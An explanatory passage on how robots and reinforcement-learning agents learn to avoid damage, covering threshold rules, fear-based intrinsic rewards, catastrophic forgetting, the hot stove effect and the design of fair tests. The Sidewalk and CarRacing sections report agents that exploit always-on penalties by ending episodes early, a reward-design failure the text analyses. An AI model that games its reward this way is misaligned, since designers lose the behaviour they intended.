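*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the same rule for animals' defences. A response that protects completely is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds the loss from responding divided by the loss from the harm. For example, if fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack is equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 flights are false alarms. Likewise, five in six objects right at the robot's threshold of 1/6 are harmless,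 so avoiding them doesn't mean that the robot has learned badly.

The exact figure for C is slightly lower, at 14%, because its burn causes a loss of 35. A robot can rarely estimate *p* well enough for the difference to matter. The robot's remaining health matters more. At 30 health, the next burn would destroy it. If its future work is worth 500 points, the threshold then drops to about 1%.

### Which features should count

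Consider two lookalikes of C, which is a dark, round plate. One is a white hot plate of the same shape, switched on. The other is a cold bowl of the same dark colour. The builder scores each difference from C between 0 and 1 and gives each feature a weight:

$$d = w_{\text{colour}} \times \text{colour difference} + w_{\text{shape}} \times \text{shape difference}$$

C has burned the robot every time, so take $e^{-d}$ as the probability that a new object will burn it too.

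| Object | Colour difference | Shape difference | Estimate if colour counts three times as much | Estimate if shape counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White hot plate | 0.8 | 0 | 9% | 45% |
| Dark bowl | 0 | 0.8 | 45% | 9% |

The weights here are 3 and 1. A robot that relies mainly on colour handles the white plate, burns itself, and leaves the safe bowl alone. One that relies mainly on shape gets both right. They had the same burn and use the same threshold, and only the weights differ. (In practice, the estimate should also have a floor. If 2% of all unfamiliar kitchen objects burn, even one that looks nothing like C has a 2% chance.)

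In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) printed model insects that ranged in small steps from fly to wasp. Wild great tits learned that dishes marked with a fly held a mealworm and dishes marked with a wasp held none. The more wasp-like an in-between model was, the later the birds went to it, and with practice they could tell a 75% wasp from a complete one. When the researchers varied the features separately for young chicks, colour affected the chicks' hesitation most, followed by size, and pattern and shape had weaker effects. Praying mantises were less discerning and treated a model halfway between fly and wasp much like a wasp. In *I remember you! Multicomponent warning signals and predator memory*, great tits could still pick out unpalatable prey by colour alone after four weeks, but did worse with pattern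 alone.

Colour helps an agent recognise wasps but is a poor guide to whether an object is hot. Shape is a better guide, but a hotplate is harmless when it's off, so a lit indicator lamp should count for more than colour or shape. A temperature reading taken from a distance would be better still, because heat causes the damage. Motion is irrelevant for a hotplate, though it would be the main warning sign for a food mixer.

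Some dangers share no visible feature. In *Generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior based on de novo categorical knowledge*, volunteers learned to sort arm movements into categories, and one group's categories combined dissimilar movements. After one movement became painful, the volunteers' fear of new movements followed the categories they had learned. Similarly, a robot with a category for "things that heat up" could apply what it learned from C to a kettle.

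### A robot that learned what hot objects look like

*Bio-inspired Reflex System for Learning Visual Information for Resilient Robotic Manipulation* describes an earlier experiment in which a robot arm at the Swiss university EPFL learned the weights from its own burns, so its builders didn't have to choose them by hand. Junge, Qiu and Hughes built a mock stove from round plates and indicator lights that they could rearrange. A red light meant that a plate was on, and any block on that plate was warm. The robot had to clear away as many blocks as possible while picking up few warm ones.

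When a heat sensor on the gripper got too warm, a simple circuit opened the gripper without waiting for a command, about twice as fast as the robot's controller could. The robot also used the sensor reading to identify which block in the overhead camera image had been hot. After each stove layout with a hot block, it retrained an object detector on all the labelled images so far. The blocks looked the same hot or cold, so the researchers included some of the background around each one to let the detector learn from the plate as well.

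The robot earned 1 point for picking up a cold block and lost 2 for a hot one. The expected reward for picking up a block was therefore (1 − *p*) − 2*p*, where *p* is the probability that the block was hot, and the robot left the block alone when *p* exceeded 1/3. It also picked blocks at random, often at first and less often over time. Its judgement improved over 30 layouts, and it assessed 14 of the last 15 perfectly.

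To check what the detector had learned, Junge and colleagues then pasted a picture of a block into 225 positions in a photo of the stove and recorded how hot the detector rated each one. The ratings were high over the plate that was on and much lower over the plate that was off. The detector had learned to use the plate and the light together, which an agent can't do if it adds up separate values for each. The resulting heat map also worked in three scenes with objects the robot had never handled.

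In the experiment, "hot" meant anything above 30 degrees, which didn't seriously damage the gripper, so the robot could treat every block as safe until the detector flagged it. A kitchen robot that can survive only two burns couldn't safely start with that assumption.

### Why an always-on penalty rewards early death

Even a careful version of this method can't deal with object E, the frayed cable, because it destroys the robot on first contact, so the examples of danger have to come from somewhere else. Sanchez, Sahin and Heard (2024), in *Fear based Intrinsic Reward as a Barrier Function for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network with a memory on a few images of situations to avoid, then penalised an agent according to how closely its current view resembled those images. The images came from an empty room in a simple grid world, and the agent had to use them in rooms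 with lava or moving obstacles. Networks that had learned their examples perfectly often failed in the new rooms, apparently because they had picked up details of the empty one.

The penalty had no minimum, so even a weak resemblance brought a small penalty. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) showed what this can lead to in a simulated world called Sidewalk. The agent sees only what is in front of it and has to walk along a pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road kills the agent and ends the episode with a reward of 0. An ordinary step also earns 0, so the agent can't learn from the reward that death is worse. An episode lasts at most 150 steps.

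With the always-on penalty, the agent paid an average of 29.6 points over 61 steps, or about 0.49 per step. At that rate, its options look like this:

| What the agent does | Approximate total |
|---|---|
| Steps into the road after 10 steps | −5 |
| Reaches the goal after 60 steps | −28 at best |
| Stays alive for all 150 steps | −73 |

The goal is worth at most 1 point, which is less than the agent loses by walking to it. The agent therefore scores highest by dying as soon as it can, even though the designers added the penalty to keep it alive.

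The problem arises because reward after death is treated as zero. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that several learning algorithms do this implicitly once an episode has ended. If every step of life gives a negative reward, zero is the best reward available. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the result termination bias. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its world works. The agent seeks certain death if all rewards are negative and avoids death if none are. Subtracting 1 from rewards that range from 0 to 1 makes death the best outcome instead of the worst.

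A designer could fix this in Sidewalk by penalizing death by more than 73 points, but that requires a death signal, which the agent lacks. The alternative is to give safe steps no penalty.

### Three thresholds in the Sidewalk world

Sanchez and colleagues recorded 38 short examples of danger, in which the agent started somewhere safe and approached the road within three actions, and 38 in which it moved in other directions. They trained a network to tell the two classes apart. During the agent's training, the network took the agent's last three views as input and estimated the probability that they belonged to the dangerous class. The agent received a penalty only if this probability exceeded a threshold.

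They trained each version with PPO for 1,000 episodes and repeated this five times:

| Method | Mean episode length | Mean penalty per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 115 steps | 0 |
| Always-on penalty | 61 steps | −29.6 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 129 steps | −6.2 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135 steps | −3.6 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108 steps | −9.5 |

With the low and middle thresholds, the agent learned what to avoid without having to die first, and it lived longer than under plain PPO. A high threshold penalises only near-perfect matches with the examples, and by the time one occurs, the agent may often be too close to the road to turn back.

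None of these agents learned the task. They hardly ever reached the goal, and their average reward from it was 0.001 or less, compared with 0.769 for earlier methods that started from a ready-made optimal policy. An agent that turned on the spot for 150 steps would have beaten every method in the table on episode length, so longer survival here shows only that the agent kept out of the road.

The ranking of the thresholds is also uncertain. Sanchez and colleagues suggest that episodes were shorter at the low threshold than at the middle one because the agent found the goal more often. But the agent earned too little reward from the goal for this to explain a difference of several steps, and with only five runs each, chance could easily explain the gap. The comparison with the always-on penalty is also imperfect, because that version evaluated single images while the others evaluated sequences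 of three.

### Learning from a demonstrator

*Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the follow-up by Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2026), treats the examples as another agent's experience. Vicarious conditioning means learning from what happens to someone else, as a child may learn to fear something by watching a parent's reaction. The learner receives a sequence of views and a value *v* for how good or bad the outcome was. It doesn't need to know the demonstrator's actions or rewards, so the demonstrator could have a different kind of body.

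In theory, the value spreads backwards from the outcome at time *T*:

$$V(t) = k\,\gamma^{T-t}\,v$$

Here *k* is how far the learner trusts the demonstrator, from 0 to 1. Suppose a fully trusted robot touches C and reports −30. With a discount γ of 0.9, the moment of contact gets −30, the moment before it −27 and the one before that −24.3. If the learner only half trusts the other robot, all three values are halved. Sanchez and colleagues set *k* to 1 throughout. They labelled each sequence as good or bad and relied on the network's similarity measure to produce the gradient, rather than calculating the discounted values explicitly.

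The threshold, or gate, works as before. If *p* is the probability that the agent's recent views match a type of demonstration, the extra reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} v\,p & \text{if } p > \text{threshold} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With *v* = −1 and a threshold of 0.6, a 70% match costs 0.7 and a 50% match costs nothing.

This time, the researchers used 26 three-step demonstrations of each type. The table gives the average length of the last 200 episodes in Sidewalk over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals, for agents that received both the reward for reaching the goal and the penalty.

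| Method | Mean episode length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 117 steps | 112–122 |
| Always-on penalty | 44 steps | 9–80 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 126 steps | 108–145 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 142 steps | 133–152 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 134 steps | 118–149 |

The middle threshold now has a clear advantage over plain PPO, though the estimates are rough, with one interval extending past the 150-step limit. Results at the high threshold were erratic. When agents learned from the penalty alone, one or two of the five runs at that setting failed badly, and the average fell to 100 steps. The researchers acknowledge that the agents still didn't solve the task.

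It is unclear why the middle setting works best. Sanchez and colleagues suggest that the low threshold triggers the penalty too rarely. But under their formula, lowering the threshold can only make the same match more likely to trigger the penalty, and in 2025 they had described the low setting as the one with the most punishment.

The second test was CarRacing, a driving game that awards points for covering new track. The researchers changed it so that touching the grass ended the episode without any signal. They used good demonstrations that kept to the middle of the lane, bad ones that headed off the road, or both. The table shows the threshold at which each kind of demonstration had its largest effect on survival.

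| Training | Mean episode length | 95% interval | Points from the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 33 steps | 30–36 | 4.66 |
| Good demonstrations (0.90) | 88 steps | 82–95 | 1.36 |
| Bad demonstrations (0.60) | 18 steps | 16–21 | 1.92 |
| Both (0.20) | 79 steps | 42–115 | 1.09 |

Warnings alone made the car crash sooner. The researchers attribute this to a conflict with the task, since the car has to stay on the track to survive but is penalized for being near its edge. The figures also fit the trap from Sidewalk. The car lost about 0.30 points per step, compared with 0.01 for the best Sidewalk agent, so ending the episode early avoided a large further loss.

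The good demonstrations may have had the opposite effect. They added about 0.53 points to the car's reward at each step, which gave it an incentive to stay alive regardless of what it had learned about lanes. The car survived almost three times as long as under plain PPO but scored less than a third of the points. Giving another car a fixed bonus for every step would show how much of the longer survival came from the demonstrations themselves.

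### What another's injury can't teach

The kitchen robot can learn from a demonstration instead of from its own first injury. This matters most for the cable, because the first injury would destroy the robot. Someone still has to produce the examples, either by approaching the danger without touching it or by losing another robot. A simulator can produce them without losing a real robot, as in OopsieVerse, provided that it models the damage well enough for what the robot learns to apply in a real kitchen.

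A spoken warning such as "Don't touch the black plate when its lamp is on" can make clear whether the colour, the place or the lamp matters, which 26 demonstrations may not. The robot can use the warning only if it can already recognise plates and lamps, an ability that pretraining can provide. The EPFL robot's detector was also pretrained, which probably helped it learn from so few burns. A robot can also learn from pretraining that stoves get hot, but not that the switch on a particular stove is broken.

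Other agents' experience is least reliable where their bodies differ from the robot's. A cook can hold a mug at 42 degrees without harm, while the robot in DamageSim loses health above 40. Drain cleaner that a cook wipes off at once may stay on the robot's wrist and eat through a seal. The robot has to use its own sensors to find such limits and to check facts that change from hour to hour, such as whether the plate is hot now. A gentle touch is often enough, but the robot has to act on the warning about the cable without checking it.

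## Keeping an avoidance and dropping it when it is mistaken

After the kitchen robot learns to avoid object C, it may forget the lesson and burn itself again, or it may needlessly avoid C for years after somebody has disconnected the plate.

### How avoiding a danger erases the lesson

In a table of values, the entry for plate C stays at −30 until the robot touches C again. In a neural network, training on mugs and spoons can also change C's value. DQN limits this by storing recent experiences in a replay buffer and training on random samples from it. But suppose the buffer holds 10,000 experiences and the robot adds 500 a day. If the robot avoids C, the last record of a burn is dropped 20 days after the burn. Then no training example keeps C's value low, and if the value drifts above 0, the robot reaches for C.

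Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, described this cycle and tried to break it. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent loses the penalty when it loses the record of the burn. Keeping every experience only delays the problem, since burns become an ever smaller share of the training data.

An agent can lose an avoidance it has learned. In a simple game built to demonstrate this, a player on a slope moves left or right and earns more the higher it stands, but dies if it goes over the top. A DQN agent soon learned to turn back in time, but with further training it ended up always moving uphill.

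Intrinsic fear adds a second network, which only learns to recognise danger:

1. After each catastrophe, the software puts the last few situations before it in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer.
2. The second network trains on equal numbers of examples from both buffers. Its output, *F*, estimates the probability that a situation will soon lead to catastrophe.
3. The software subtracts this fear, multiplied by a weight λ, from the target that Q-learning trains towards:

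$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep them all. Suppose the robot's main network has drifted back to predicting 5 for C. If the gripper moves towards the plate, a fear of 0.9 with a weight of 10 lowers the target to about −4, so the robot can relearn to avoid the plate without another burn.

In the slope game, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In a second test, balancing a pole on a cart, ordinary DQN settled into a constant rate of failures, while DQN with intrinsic fear did far better. The method worked reliably only when the danger buffer covered the last 20 steps before a failure. When the buffer covered five, the warning often came too late to keep the pole balanced. In three Atari games, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher than DQN, but in Seaquest it lost lives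 about as often.

Lipton and colleagues also tried training DQN more often on its catastrophes, without a fear network, and found no improvement. They proved that an accurate fear network reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward lost per step is at most λ, the weight on the fear penalty, times the share of time the best policy spends in the danger zone. If that share is 1%, the limit is 0.005 at the weight they used for Atari, but 0.4 at the weight of 40 they used for the slope.

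The agent still has to experience the catastrophes that fill the danger buffer. Sanchez and colleagues avoided this in the Sidewalk world by training their danger network on recorded approaches to the road.

### Forgetting after a change of task

An agent can also forget when its task changes. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four kinds of parking space in turn, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which discards its experience after each update, lost the first skill as soon as the second task began. SAC, whose replay buffer held a million steps, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, when newer data was already replacing the old. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) notes that the training data shifts even faster with very small buffers.

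When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random, the agents did about as well on each as agents trained on that task alone, so the networks had enough capacity for all four. The researchers also added elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to PPO, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. EWC reduced the average loss of performance on those tasks only from 0.90 to 0.76.

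An agent can forget a safety rule even when the rule stays the same. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm do several jobs beside a coffee mug that it must not tip over. An agent trained by constrained reinforcement learning had a burst of violations when the job changed from turning a tap to pressing a button, and another when it later returned to the button.

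The paper's own method, Safe EWC, subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward and protects important weights. It committed almost two thirds fewer violations than the constrained agent, but its success rate was only 14%, compared with the constrained agent's 85%. Because the arm rarely finished the job, it probably had fewer chances to tip the mug. In another test, a running robot had to obey a speed limit while repeatedly losing and regaining a leg. Safe EWC earned slightly more reward than the constrained agent and broke the limit less often, though its violations varied widely between runs.

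If the builder can list every unsafe move, it is possible to guarantee that an agent will still avoid them after retraining. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) calculate a range for each network weight within which the agent's preferred action avoids all the listed moves. After every training update, the software pushes any weight outside its range back in. They trained agents to cross a small frozen lake, then retrained them on one with holes in different places. Back on the first lake, 10% of runs were safe after ordinary retraining and 60% after retraining with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). With the weight limits, all the runs were safe, and the agents still learned the new lake. But the method needs a finite set of situations, which a kitchen robot with a camera doesn't have.

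A robot can also store a record of a burn outside its network, as an episodic memory or a written warning, where training can't overwrite it. This record also matters for an agent whose network never changes if its damage signal stops as soon as it leaves the harmful work.

### Pain that stops when the work stops

Maass studied this problem in September 2026 with 2,000 simulated floor layers. Each starts work at 16 and can continue until 65, with a knee whose resistance to wear is hidden. The worker feels a cost from the jobs it is doing, but nothing from jobs it has set aside. Once a year, it divides its time among eight kinds of work. For each job *j*, it has an estimate of output, $\hat{y}_j$, and of felt cost, $\hat{c}_j$, and it chooses shares of its time $a_j$ by solving

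$$\max_a \sum_j a_j \hat{y}_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_j \hat{c}_j \le 0.38$$

When the worker does a job, it updates both of its estimates for that job. Its estimates for other jobs drift back to their starting values at a set forgetting rate. The starting value for felt cost is 0, so the worker expects a job it has never done, or has forgotten, to be painless.

Take three jobs with the outputs used in the simulation and felt costs invented for illustration: laying floors (output 100, cost 0.6), laying carpet (90, 0.5) and screed work, which means levelling the surface underneath (75, 0.3). Ignoring limits on how much of each job is available, the yearly plans are:

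| Year | Remembers everything | Remembers only last year | Remembers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% floors | 100% floors | 100% floors |
| 2 | 63% floors, 37% carpet | 63% floors, 37% carpet | 100% floors |
| 3 | 63% floors, 37% screed | 63% floors, 37% screed | 100% floors |
| 4 | 27% floors, 73% screed | 63% floors, 37% carpet | 100% floors |

Pain first drives the worker to carpet work, the best-paid job whose pain it hasn't yet felt, rather than to the least painful job. Only the worker with a full memory reduces the pain it actually feels to 0.38. The worker that remembers one year goes back to carpet work because it has forgotten that this job hurts too.

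The worker without memory never changes its plan. It plans each year before that year's pain arrives and has already forgotten the previous year's pain. Every pain value in the plan is therefore 0, so the limit never restricts it. Maass proves this for any agent in the same position. In a check on 1,000 simulated bodies, feeling pain without remembering it added exactly 0 years.

| Simulated worker | Career ends at | Career output | Time kneeling, last five years |
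|---|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing | 55.2 | 33.7 | 70% |
| Feels, keeps only the latest readings | 56.2 | 34.3 | 70% |
| Feels and remembers | 59.6 | 36.1 | 44% |

Feeling without lasting memory accounts for one of the 4.4 working years gained, but that figure varies between 0.5 and 1.0 with tiny changes in how the simulation breaks ties between equally good plans. The simulated worker without lasting memory went back to heavy work 6.6 times in an average career, while the one with memory never did. With memory, 69.3% of the bodies gained working years and none lost any, because the rest reached 65 either way. However, 23.1% of bodies produced less.

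These gains depend on the worker starting out ignorant. A worker that felt no pain but assumed from the start that every job was twice as hard on the knees as usual lasted until age 61.6, though it produced slightly less than the one that remembered. Policies trained across many simulated bodies gained only 0.65 years from pain, because they had already learned much of what they could learn from it. When Maass capped kneeling time for everyone, workers with pain and memory ended their careers a year earlier on average than those without.

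Maass argues that feeling damage is worthwhile only if an individual can't predict the threat, can avoid it easily and would lose a lot by ignoring it. In a simulated fleet that met these conditions, each machine had a hidden defect that made one of eight kinds of work dangerous, and a third incident ended its service. The task resembles that of a robot that has to find one harmful object among several. Trained policies lost 15% of machines when they had both the damage signal and memory, 55% without the signal and 53% without the memory. Agents trained by a different method didn't need the memory module, even when Maass also hid their previous actions from them. Maass concludes by elimination that the damage signal itself served as a record, because it reflects what the agent has just done.

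Memory shortened the service of the simulated care robot that lifts patients. The robot stayed in certified service for 51 months if it felt nothing, 323 if it felt current wear, and 289 if it also remembered its worst readings. It didn't need memory to find the gentlest task because it could calculate the strain of every task from its motor signals, including tasks it hadn't tried. Remembering only made it more cautious, and the time it spent on its gentlest task rose from 24% to 44%. Episodic memory didn't consistently help the bricklayer in the earlier study by Maass and colleagues either.

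### The hot stove effect

The care robot kept receiving new readings, but an agent that avoids something completely gets none, so it can't discover that it was wrong. Mark Twain joked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid won't sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this problem the hot stove effect. An agent discovers its mistake if it overrates an object, because it keeps using it, but not if it underrates the object and stays away.

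Suppose a mug brings 5 nine times in ten but scalds the robot once in ten, for an outcome of −30. Its average value is

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-30) = 1.5$$

The mug is worth using, provided someone repairs the robot between injuries. If the robot gives up the mug after its first injury, it has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88 probability of doing so within 20 contacts. On average, it handles the mug ten times and earns 15 points in total, whereas it would have earned 150 over a hundred contacts.

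Accurate records don't solve the problem. Suppose the robot stores every outcome and stops using the mug only when the average falls below 0. One injury in the first six contacts is enough to bring the average below 0, and a longer run of bad luck can do the same later. The chance of this happening at some point is two in three. Once the robot stops using the mug, it records no further outcomes that could raise the average.

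Denrell (2024) showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if the learner uses an object less instead of avoiding it completely. In one example, outcomes average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples two outcomes, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. An initial average of 1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average after ten more outcomes, but an initial average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after one more. Across learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% are below 0.

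Bayesian learners, who account for sample size, are right on average. But under standard assumptions, most still end up too pessimistic, while a minority are too optimistic by a larger amount.

People also show the hot stove effect. In an experiment with hundreds of repeated gambles, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* found it stronger than earlier research had suggested. *The road not taken* (2026) found signs of a lasting bias in an experiment with unpleasant outcomes but not in one with pleasant outcomes. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* describes a related problem in which people attend to only some features of an object. For instance, a robot that judges plates only by shape may never learn that the indicator lamp shows which ones are hot.

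### Extinction and relapse

If the robot touches the disconnected plate, its avoidance begins to weaken, which psychologists call extinction. In animals, extinction usually doesn't erase the original learning. Pavlov found that a dog's extinguished response partly came back after a rest. In later experiments by Mark Bouton and others, rats learned to fear a signal in one box and lost the fear in another, but feared the signal again when they returned to the first box.

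Maass's simulations use a memory rule that can produce both kinds of relapse. It stores the worst harm felt in a situation, *P*, permanently, and keeps a separate record of safety, *U*. If *i* is the harm felt at a given step, from 0 to 1, the rule is

$$P \leftarrow \max(P, i) \qquad U \leftarrow (1-\lambda_{\text{dec}})\,U + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,(1-i)$$

The last term applies only when the agent is exposed to the situation. Avoidance is weighted *P* minus weighted *U*, limited to the range 0 to 1. Suppose both weights are 1, both rates are 0.1 and a burn has set *P* to 1. Ten safe contacts raise *U* to 0.65, so avoidance falls to 0.35. After ten more steps without contact, *U* fades to 0.23 and avoidance rises back to 0.77 without a new burn.

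The rule also applies each record, in weakened form, to similar situations. If a workshop counts as half similar to the kitchen, ten safe contacts in the workshop remove all avoidance there but leave avoidance of 0.67 in the kitchen. The remaining avoidance is sensible if somebody may switch the kitchen plate on again, but wasteful if an electrician has removed the plate from the circuit.

Successful avoidance prevents extinction. In 1953, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne reported on dogs that had learned to jump a barrier to avoid a strong shock. After the experimenters switched off the shocks, dogs could go on jumping for hundreds of trials. Each jump ended safely whether or not the danger was still there, so jumping gave the dogs no evidence that the shocks had stopped.

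Protective equipment can have the same effect. Suppose the robot uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule and predicts a burn of 1 from C. It has also learned that an oven glove cancels the burn, so the glove has a value of −1. When the robot picks up the cold plate with the glove on, it predicts no burn and gets none. The error is 0, so C's value stays at 1 however often this happens. To learn that the plate is safe, the robot has to touch it without the glove.

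### Checking whether the danger has gone

Random exploration eventually corrects a mistaken avoidance, but only by touching everything, including objects that are still dangerous. A scheduled retest is more selective. Suppose the robot could use C once a day, and each day there is a 1% chance that someone disconnects the plate for good. If the robot tests C every *T* days and each test of a hot plate costs *c* points, the average total cost of failed tests and late discovery is roughly

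$$\frac{c}{0.01\,T} + \frac{5T}{2}$$

This is lowest when *T* is √(2*c*/0.05). A brief fingertip touch that loses 2 points is worth repeating about every nine days, while a full grasp that loses 30 is worth repeating only about every 35 days. The plate stays hot for 100 days on average, so full grasps would burn the robot about three times before the plate was safe, enough to destroy the robot. Fingertip tests would lose about 22 points over the same period.

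When an object does harm at random, like the mug, one safe test is little evidence that it is harmless. Denrell's results suggest that the builder should instead fix the number of test contacts in advance. This gives an unbiased average, because the bias arises when early outcomes determine how many more the learner collects. But if the robot starts at full health and nobody repairs it, a trial of 20 contacts with the mug has a 32% chance of destroying the robot.

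Letting the memory fade requires no schedule. If C's value moves a tenth of the way back to 5 each day, it rises above 0 after 19 days and the robot tries the plate again with a full grasp, whether or not the plate has cooled. If the plate is still hot, the third burn comes on day 38. Denrell and March found the same trade-off in general. Slower learning and less reliable recall make a learner more willing to retry things, but also slower to abandon options that really are bad. The value also has to fade towards a positive number, because if it faded towards 0 it would never rise above 0 and the robot would have no reason to touch C.

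A bonus for uncertainty makes an action more attractive when the agent has rarely tried it. One well-known rule, UCB1, adds a bonus proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

where *t* is the number of decisions so far and *n* is how often the agent chose that action. With outcomes between −30 and 5, the usual scaling multiplies this by 35. If walking past has a known value of 0 and gets no bonus, a robot that starts by touching C walks past once, then touches it twice more. The third burn destroys it on its fourth decision. Maass likewise warns that optimism about untried options, which helps an agent find rewards, is a hazard when their costs are unknown. A builder who uses such a bonus should apply it only to tests the robot can survive, such as the fingertip touch.

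The robot loses no health by asking somebody, but asking takes up that person's time and the answer may be wrong. If a cook says that plate C is off, handling it is worthwhile if the chance that it is still hot is below one in seven. The robot can then check the answer by touching the plate with a fingertip.

Asking other robots may not help if they all share the same record of the burn and avoid object C, the plate, because of it. Denrell describes a similar problem with online reviews. Customers avoid badly reviewed products and mostly review what they buy, so bad reviews last longer than good ones. The robot needs to ask someone who still uses the plate or has another way to check it. The robot can't retest object E, the frayed cable, so it should keep avoiding E until a person inspects or replaces the cable.

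## Comparing single-trial learning with reinforcement learning on the same task

The kitchen robot can store a single burn as an event and act on it, or it can let repeated penalties lower the value it assigns to an object. A builder choosing between these methods should test both on the same task and measure more than learning speed, because a robot that avoids every object after its first burn also learns quickly.

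### A fair test

Give each robot five objects it has never met, one of which burns on every touch, and proceed as follows:

1. Let the robot work through the objects round after round. Add up the health it loses before it reliably avoids the harmful one, which might mean walking past it 20 times in a row.
2. Over the same rounds, count how often it walks past safe objects. This is its false avoidance.
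3. Introduce lookalikes, some hot and some cold, that share either the shape or the colour of the harmful object.
4. Keep the harmful object away for a month, bring it back, and check whether the robot still avoids it.
5. Disconnect the object and count the rounds until the robot uses it again.

A burn from a lookalike in step 3 could refresh the memory that step 4 tests, so each of the last three steps should start from a fresh copy of the trained robot. Experiments with animals need separate groups instead. If a burn destroys a robot, a replacement continues with the same learned values, and the lost health still counts toward the total. Both methods also need the same sensors and starting expectations, since an optimistic starting value alone can cause extra burns under Q-learning.

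Suppose the test lasts 20 rounds and the harmful object comes third in each. As before, a safe object brings 5, and a burn brings −30 and takes 35 points of health.

| What the robot does | Health lost | Safe objects it gives up | Total outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches nothing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gives up everything after one burn | 35 | 4 | −20 |
| Gives up the harmful object after one burn | 35 | 0 | 370 |
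| Gives up the harmful object after two burns | 70 | 0 | 340 |
| Gives up the harmful object after 16 burns, with free replacements | 560 | 0 | −80 |

A robot that touches nothing avoids every harmful object, so every test should include one as a baseline. A learner is useful only if its total outcome is better than that robot's. Learning from one burn instead of two gains only 30 points here, but it would matter far more to a robot that starts with 60 health.

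The builder should also move the objects between rounds, to distinguish a robot that avoids the object from one that avoids its place. Changing which object is hot distinguishes learning from an older preference. Half the robots get a hot dark plate and a cold white bowl, and the other half get a cold dark plate and a hot white bowl. If both halves avoid the dark plate, they didn't learn to avoid it from being burned.

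A trained robot that encounters the hot plate 100 times without injury could still have an injury rate of about 3% per encounter. At that rate, the chance of 100 injury-free encounters is 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%, so the test rules out only rates above about 3%. A robot with a 3% injury rate that encountered the plate ten times a day would burn itself every three or four days on average. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 injury-free encounters, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures also assume that the encounters are independent, and 100 encounters with the same plate under the same lamp provide little evidence of how the robot would behave in another kitchen.

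### When one injury is evidence enough

Fast learning is only an advantage if the lesson is right. Suppose a fraction *q* of objects always harm the robot, for an outcome of −30. The rest are like the mug that scalds one time in ten, which averages +1.5 and is worth using. An object has just injured the robot on first contact. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is the kind that always harms is

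$$P = \frac{q}{q + 0.1\,(1-q)}$$

and touching it again is worth −30*P* + 1.5(1 − *P*). This is negative when *P* exceeds 4.8%, which happens when *q* exceeds 0.15/30.15, or about 0.5%.

| Share of objects that always harm | Probability after one injury | Value of the next touch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.2 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0 |
| 2% | 17% | −3.8 |
| 20% | 71% | −21 |

Avoiding an object after one injury is worthwhile even if only one object in 200 is of the bad kind, because failing to avoid a bad object loses the agent 30 points, while avoiding an object unnecessarily loses it 1.5.

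However, this compares only the next touch with walking past, and leaves out the information another touch provides. If that touch does no harm, the object can't be the kind that always harms, and the robot can keep using it. Suppose the robot would use the object ten more times after a harmless retest, but give it up after a second injury. Then the retest is worthwhile unless more than 4.8% of objects always harm. With a hundred further uses, the limit is 31%. Because of the hot stove effect, a robot that always stops after one injury would miss these gains.

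The higher limits apply only if somebody repairs the robot between injuries, since a hundred uses of the milder kind of object would cause about ten injuries. With 65 health and no repairs, the kitchen robot can survive only one more burn. Slow averaging therefore suits objects that the robot will use often and that cause only minor injuries. If the injury is severe and the robot can do without the object, giving up after one injury is better.

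### The time between injuries

Counting burns may also be a misleading way to compare an animal with a machine, because the number an animal needs can depend on the time between burns. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before a drop of sugar water. Mice given pairings about a minute apart began licking at the tone after 94 pairings on average, while mice given pairings ten minutes apart needed 8.8. Despite this difference, both groups took about an hour and a half of total training to learn.

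The same pattern held at gaps of 30 seconds and five minutes, where mice needed 176 and 16.7 pairings respectively. It did not hold at a gap of one hour, where proportional scaling predicted learning after 1.3 pairings but the mice took 3.6.

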